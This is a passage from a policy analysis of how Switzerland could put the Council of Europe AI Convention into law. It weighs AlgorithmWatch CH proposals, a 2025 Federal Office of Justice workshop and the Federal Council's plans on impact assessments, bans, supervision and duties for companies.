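Müller and Pannatier's proposals would change his position most. They would extend the ban on discrimination to the company and require it to assess and audit the tool. They would also lighten his burden of proof and let an organisation bring a case for older applicants as a group. But the detailed demands for notice and reasons appear in the part of the paper on public administration, and the part on recruitment does not mention them. Their wording is general, so Müller and Pannatier may well want the same for private employers. Without notice, the man might never know that he had a claim, and the lighter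 burden of proof would be of little use.

### The workshop of October 2025

The Federal Office of Justice discussed these questions on 27 October 2025, before it had finished the draft law, with about 60 people from politics, public administration, business, universities and civil society. The Office's list of participants includes economiesuisse, Google, UBS, the trade union Syndicom and the Federal Commission against Racism. Müller attended for AlgorithmWatch. Pannatier is not on the list, so the discussion is not evidence of Pannatier's views.

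Small groups worked on nine themes. The group on impact assessments discussed how to identify risks early and prevent harm. The group on equality discussed what Swiss law needs against algorithmic discrimination, and the group on automated decisions discussed which safeguards should apply in the public and private sectors. Expédition Futur, a politically neutral non-profit organisation from Bern, ran the event and wrote the summary, *Comment mettre en œuvre la convention du Conseil de l’Europe sur l’IA* (2025), for the Office. The summary records a range of opinions, which it does not present as representative.

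Participants broadly agreed that transparency, traceability and accountability should apply in both the public and private sectors. They disagreed about how uniform the rules should be and who should be responsible for meeting them. In the group on automated decisions, some wanted AI suppliers to share the duties, because small firms that use AI systems often lack the resources for a thorough risk analysis. Others replied that the main responsibility should stay with those using the systems, since they decide the purpose and setting. In the discussion on equality, participants wanted suppliers to assess and reduce the risks, because suppliers shape the systems. Participants also wanted researchers to have access to the relevant data.

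The two positions can be combined. The supplier of a recruitment tool can test it once for age bias and give the results to every customer, which would save small firms much of the cost. But a firm might then set the tool to favour recent graduates and exclude most older applicants, without changing the software. Müller and Pannatier likewise argue that discrimination can come from a system's purpose or use. The supplier's test can therefore shorten the firm's own assessment but not replace it.

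The factsheets had already raised the concerns that a new assessment could duplicate the one for data protection and that too heavy a framework could discourage people from using it. Both concerns are more about how the assessment is designed than whether it is needed. A company could add questions about discrimination and other rights to its data protection assessment, and do a separate assessment only when its system uses no personal data. Article 16 also allows graduated measures, so a tool that sorts office supplies need not be examined as closely as one that sorts job applicants.

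Many participants also opposed a "Swiss Finish", meaning Swiss rules that go beyond European requirements. This is a weak objection to impact assessments in general, because both the Convention and the EU's AI Act provide for them, as the Office fédéral de la justice notes. It is a stronger objection to the breadth of Müller and Pannatier's demand, which would require an assessment for every public system that fully or partly automates decisions. Even a small commune with a simple scoring program would have to do one, and the burden would depend on whether the law allowed a short version for such cases.

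## What kind of Swiss law should put the Convention into effect?

Parliament could require assessments of AI systems in a new AI act, in the Data Protection Act or in separate laws on health, transport and employment. It could also leave much of the detail to industry. The choice affects who must comply, who can change the rules later and whether anyone enforces them. Müller and Pannatier took a position on this in their 2024 paper for AlgorithmWatch CH. The paper predates the Federal Council's plan, so it does not show what Pannatier thinks of that plan or of the government's work since.

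### Several laws instead of one

Müller and Pannatier doubt that a single "AI law" could achieve everything they want, because their goals range from fundamental rights to democracy and sustainability. A ban on discriminatory hiring software, a right for researchers to examine a social media platform's data, and limits on the market power of large technology companies have little in common legally. They therefore want targeted changes in several fields of law and horizontal rules that apply across all fields, such as constitutional rights, protection against discrimination, and data protection.

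A government review of individual sectors supports the horizontal part. BAKOM found that very different sectors face similar problems with transparency, data protection and discrimination, though the sectors weight these problems differently. If each federal office solved them alone, people's protection would depend on the industry they were dealing with. Some activities, such as hiring, also take place in almost every industry, so rules on hiring software don't fit naturally in a health law or a transport law.

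Müller and Pannatier also want the law to regulate systems by their effects and, where possible, avoid a technical definition of AI. Suppose a commune ranks applicants for subsidised flats using either a machine-learning model or a fixed points table in a spreadsheet. A family wrongly ranked last loses the flat either way. If the law adopted the Convention's definition of AI, which is limited to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, it might cover only the model.

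An effects-based law avoids that gap, but it must specify which effects it covers, or it would apply even to ordinary spreadsheets. Some duties, such as labelling AI-generated images, also need a definition of AI. Müller and Pannatier themselves use a technical criterion when they propose banning certain forms of predictive policing only where these rely on complex algorithmic systems.

The business federation economiesuisse also wants technology-neutral rules and sector-specific answers to concrete gaps, and it too rejects the EU's AI Act as a model. But it considers many Swiss laws already "AI-ready" and thinks isolated corrections are enough. An FAQ on its website gives the example of a firm that offers investment advice, which must obey financial services law even if it uses AI for its analysis. The example works because financial services law already contains suitable duties, but Swiss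 law lacks such duties on age discrimination by private employers.

economiesuisse also opposes restricting the technology to prevent problems in advance. Correcting problems afterwards can work if people notice them, as a customer would notice a wrong bill. It works less well for an applicant who never learns that software ranked him.

### What the Federal Council plans

In February 2025, the Federal Council chose to ratify the Convention, with legal changes that are as sector-specific as possible. It could instead have continued without any new AI rules, an option set out in the report by BAKOM (OFCOM in English). According to OFCOM's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), general rules will cover only key areas relevant to fundamental rights, such as data protection. Non-binding measures will supplement them.

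The Federal Office of Justice is drafting the cross-cutting rules, OFCOM coordinates the non-binding measures, and specialised offices regulate their own fields, as the Federal Roads Office does for automated driving. The draft act will contain rules on transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. Müller and Pannatier ask for measures on most of these subjects and for better access to legal remedies. OFCOM does not list legal remedies, but the draft may cover them under another heading.

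The Federal Council has rejected a comprehensive AI law on the EU model. The choice between a special AI act and changes to existing laws is still open, according to the summary of the October 2025 workshop published by the Office fédéral de la justice (Federal Office of Justice). Several groups there opposed a special act and preferred to extend the laws on data protection, product safety and product liability. Müller and Pannatier's position is compatible with either solution. A short act with duties that apply across sectors would fit it, as long as Parliament also changed the law in other fields.

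In its reply of 14 May 2025 to an interpellation, a formal question from a member of Parliament, the Federal Council gave a practical reason for not copying the AI Act (datenrecht.ch, *Interpellation Marti (25.3199)*). Swiss companies that sell AI products in the EU must follow the Act anyway, and equivalent Swiss rules would not give them easier access to the EU market unless Switzerland and the EU also amended their agreement on recognising each other's product tests. The Federal Council therefore opposes a law on the safety of AI products across all sectors but leaves room for product rules in individual sectors. Müller and Pannatier go only slightly further, asking the government to examine how Swiss rules on product safety and liability can remain compatible with EU law.

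Marti also asked why the plan left out sustainability. The Federal Council replied that it would examine the subject separately, and it supported a parliamentary request to look into AI's power consumption. The Federal Office of Justice likewise treats sustainability as outside the Convention and its own mandate. But Müller and Pannatier want AI providers to measure, publish and reduce their systems' environmental effects. Even an ambitious implementing law would probably leave these demands to other legislation.

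One of the two documents OFCOM published on 28 October 2026 covers the sector-specific part of the plan. It is based on a survey of all federal agencies and lists current and planned measures in fields such as transport, energy, health and the media. Any new duties will still have to come from each sector's own rules.

### How much should be voluntary?

Müller and Pannatier want the rules written into statutes. They object to leaving too much to standard-setting, which they call opaque and dominated by industry. Their concern is democratic legitimacy, since Parliament debates statutes in public and voters can demand a referendum on them, but neither has such control over a technical committee.

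The government gives voluntary measures a larger role. On 10 February 2026, Federal Councillor Rösti chaired a discussion of industry commitments, codes of ethics and standards, including ideas from the media and energy industries. According to the Federal Council's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026), the participants broadly welcomed combining a legal framework with non-binding measures. The main argument for the non-binding measures was that they are faster, since legislation usually takes several years. The press release mentions participants from civil society but does not name them, so it is not evidence of AlgorithmWatch CH's view.

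OFCOM's second document of October 2026 is a guide for associations and companies that want to write their own AI code. It contains blocks of text at three levels of detail and a suggested procedure for agreeing on a code. An association could use the guide to have its members label their chatbots long before a statute requires this. Voluntary codes are therefore useful while the law is pending, but they are a poor substitute for it, because a company can decline to join and a rejected job applicant could rarely base a claim on a code that the employer never adopted.

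Between a purely private code and a statute lie several mixed forms, which the Bundesamt für Justiz (again the Federal Office of Justice) calls co-regulation:

- The statute sets general principles, and a standards body works out the details.
- The statute refers to a particular technical standard and so makes it binding.
- The statute requires companies to follow the "state of the art", which changes as private standards change.
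- Private bodies write a code or certification scheme, and a public authority approves it.

Swiss data protection law already has rules on codes of conduct and certification. No comparable mechanism exists for AI, and the Office says the new legislation must settle what legal force such instruments will have.

Müller and Pannatier's objection is stronger against some of these forms than others. If a statute requires employers to test hiring software for discrimination by age and sex, and a technical standard specifies how many applications the test needs, Parliament has decided the political question and left a technical one to specialists. If the statute merely requires a test according to the state of the art, a standards committee may end up deciding whether the test covers age. Müller and Pannatier oppose only "excessive" outsourcing, so they could probably accept the first arrangement.

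The Convention's explanatory report recommends that standards come from a transparent and inclusive process. Such a process would make them less opaque, but Parliament still would not have voted on them. Some workshop participants wanted standards, ordinances and regular revisions because AI changes quickly. An ordinance may be a good compromise for technical details, because the Federal Council can amend it faster than Parliament can amend a statute, and it binds companies that would never sign a code.

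### Which uses should Switzerland ban?

Müller and Pannatier regard bans as a last resort, for uses whose effects on people's rights are disproportionate and incompatible with a democratic society. They want to prohibit:

- biometric recognition in publicly accessible places, both live and afterwards;
- certain other biometric analyses, such as emotion recognition, with narrow exceptions, for instance for people with disabilities;
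- biometric sorting of people by especially sensitive characteristics;
- certain forms of predictive policing;
- certain forms of social scoring, by public bodies or companies.

The bans would also cover selling, distributing and exporting the technology. Article 16 of the Convention only obliges Switzerland to consider bans or moratoriums, and it mentions neither sale nor export. Switzerland could therefore examine every item on Müller and Pannatier's list, ban none and still comply. The Federal Office of Justice calls the choice primarily political.

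The Office considers statutory bans on public authorities largely symbolic. The constitution already forbids the state to interfere with a fundamental right without a legal basis, or to violate the core of the right. Parliament could also repeal a statutory ban at any time. The Office suggests instead allowing certain uses only where Parliament has expressly authorised them.

Any statute can be repealed, so the possibility of repeal does not make a ban useless. Suppose a federal police unit believes that a general provision lets it run facial recognition on recordings from a railway station. An explicit ban would stop it, and passers-by would not need a court to interpret the general provision. The Office's alternative would have almost the same effect until Parliament passed a specific authorisation. Cantonal police are a harder case because federal law might not be able to settle the matter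 for them.

Bans would change more in the private sector, because these constitutional limits do not apply to companies and Parliament would have to prohibit a practice explicitly. If a shopping centre used cameras to analyse its customers' emotions, data protection law would apply, but emotion recognition itself would not be illegal.

Marti asked the government in an interpellation about banning particular practices, such as social scoring. The Federal Council replied that its approach allows such bans if necessary, but that it was too early to name any. The reply did not address Müller and Pannatier's actual proposals. OFCOM's October 2026 list of subjects for the draft does not mention bans, although they could appear under risk assessment.

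At the workshop, several groups were very reluctant to support new bans, while the group on democracy favoured writing selected bans into statute. Pannatier was not on the list of participants, so the evidence that Pannatier supports bans comes from the joint paper.

### Who would supervise?

Switzerland does not yet have the independent oversight that Article 26 requires. No Swiss authority covers the Convention's whole scope, according to the Federal Office of Justice, and some authorities are not independent enough. The Data Protection and Information Commissioner deals with personal data, the financial regulator FINMA with banks and insurers, and OFCOM with parts of telecommunications and the media. Cantonal authorities supervise cantonal law.

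This division leaves gaps. If a bank uses software to select job applicants, FINMA can examine how the bank manages its AI risks and the Commissioner can examine how it handles the applicants' data, but neither has the general task of preventing discrimination in hiring.

Parliament will have to give one or more authorities this wider responsibility. A new federal AI authority could bring scarce specialists together and give people one place to complain, but it would overlap with existing regulators. Those regulators know their sectors, but dividing the work among them could produce contradictory decisions. The Office therefore wants rules on coordination if several authorities are responsible. The government had not yet chosen between these options when it prepared the workshop in October 2025.

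The 2024 paper gives Parliament little help with this choice. Müller and Pannatier call for supervision but do not say which authority should provide it or what powers it should have. This is a weakness, because the impact assessments and audits they propose will achieve little if nobody checks them. Their other demands, to prevent discrimination and regulate systems by their effects, suggest that the authority would at least need to be able to examine more than personal data.

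In the workshop discussion of democracy, some participants suggested an independent "Swissmedic for AI", modelled on the agency that authorises medicines in Switzerland. Participants in the discussion of supervision wanted supervision to cover the providers of large models, because many other applications depend on those models. The summary also records the view, from a business perspective, that supervision should remain with the state and not pass to private bodies.

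### How much should the law require of companies?

The Federal Council told Marti that the rules would mainly affect state actors, but that companies would also have duties "where necessary" if fundamental rights were potentially affected. In *Ein Rechtsrahmen für KI in der Schweiz*, the Zurich legal scholar Thouvenin (2026) sees very few cases in which the Convention makes such duties necessary. One is where a constitutional right has direct horizontal effect, which he thinks is probably true only of equal pay. The other is where companies' activities affect how democracy functions, as those of the media and large platforms can. The Federal Office of Justice also includes cases of indirect horizontal effect.

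Thouvenin also opposes a general transparency duty for companies that develop or use AI. Such a duty would restrict their economic freedom and property rights, including trade secrets, so it would have to serve a public interest and be proportionate. He doubts that it could meet these conditions, and adds that even developers often cannot explain exactly how a system reaches its result. But he accepts transparency duties that serve a specific public interest in particular sectors, for instance where medical devices, self-driving vehicles or critical infrastructure use AI.

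This is a good argument against making every company explain every system, even software that plans its deliveries, but Müller and Pannatier do not clearly ask for that. They want strict transparency duties for public authorities and more specific ones for companies. Platforms would have to explain how their recommendation systems work, and providers of large generative models would have to disclose how they reduce risks to rights and democracy. Thouvenin, too, thinks the Convention requires action on platforms, among other areas.

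Thouvenin does not include hiring among his examples, but his test could justify transparency there too, because protecting applicants from discrimination is a specific public interest. He leaves discrimination and supervision to separate articles, so his argument does not address Müller and Pannatier's main demand concerning companies, which is that the ban on discrimination should cover them too.

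Thouvenin also recommends that Parliament go beyond the Convention's minimum where this makes sense in Swiss law, for example with the duty to inform people about automated decisions.
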